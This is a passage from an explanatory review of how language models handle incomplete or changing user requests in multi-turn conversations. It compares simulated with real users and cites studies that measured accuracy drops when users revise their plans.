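Simulated users also pass on information more reliably than real users do. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user eventually revealed every piece of information unless the model solved the task first. Laban and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which people who had to convey an instruction through a chat did so in full only 34% of the time. They therefore expect models to do worse with real users than in their simulation. But real users can correct a wrong assumption as soon as they see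 it, which the simulated users rarely did.

### Preferences that form after an answer

The simulated users all had a fixed list of wishes, and M R and colleagues' participants could look at the target photograph throughout. But many users don't know exactly what they want when they begin. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems and distinguishes three reasons why a request might leave out a detail. Somebody who asks for a birthday card may not care about the font, so there is no need to ask about it. They may know that the card is for their grandmother but not have said so, in which case a question will bring this out. Or they may not know whether they want a joke or a poem until they see one of each.

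A question about the joke or the poem has little value under the formula, because the likely reply is "I don't know". Two short drafts would be more useful, but the model may keep building on a version the user has rejected, which is the risk Laban and colleagues found. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, accuracy also fell by 5.6 percentage points when a user proposed a change and adopted it, and by 8.1 points when the user considered a change and then kept the original plan. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation. This could also help someone who has worked out what they want by looking at drafts, because the new conversation would leave out the rejected versions.
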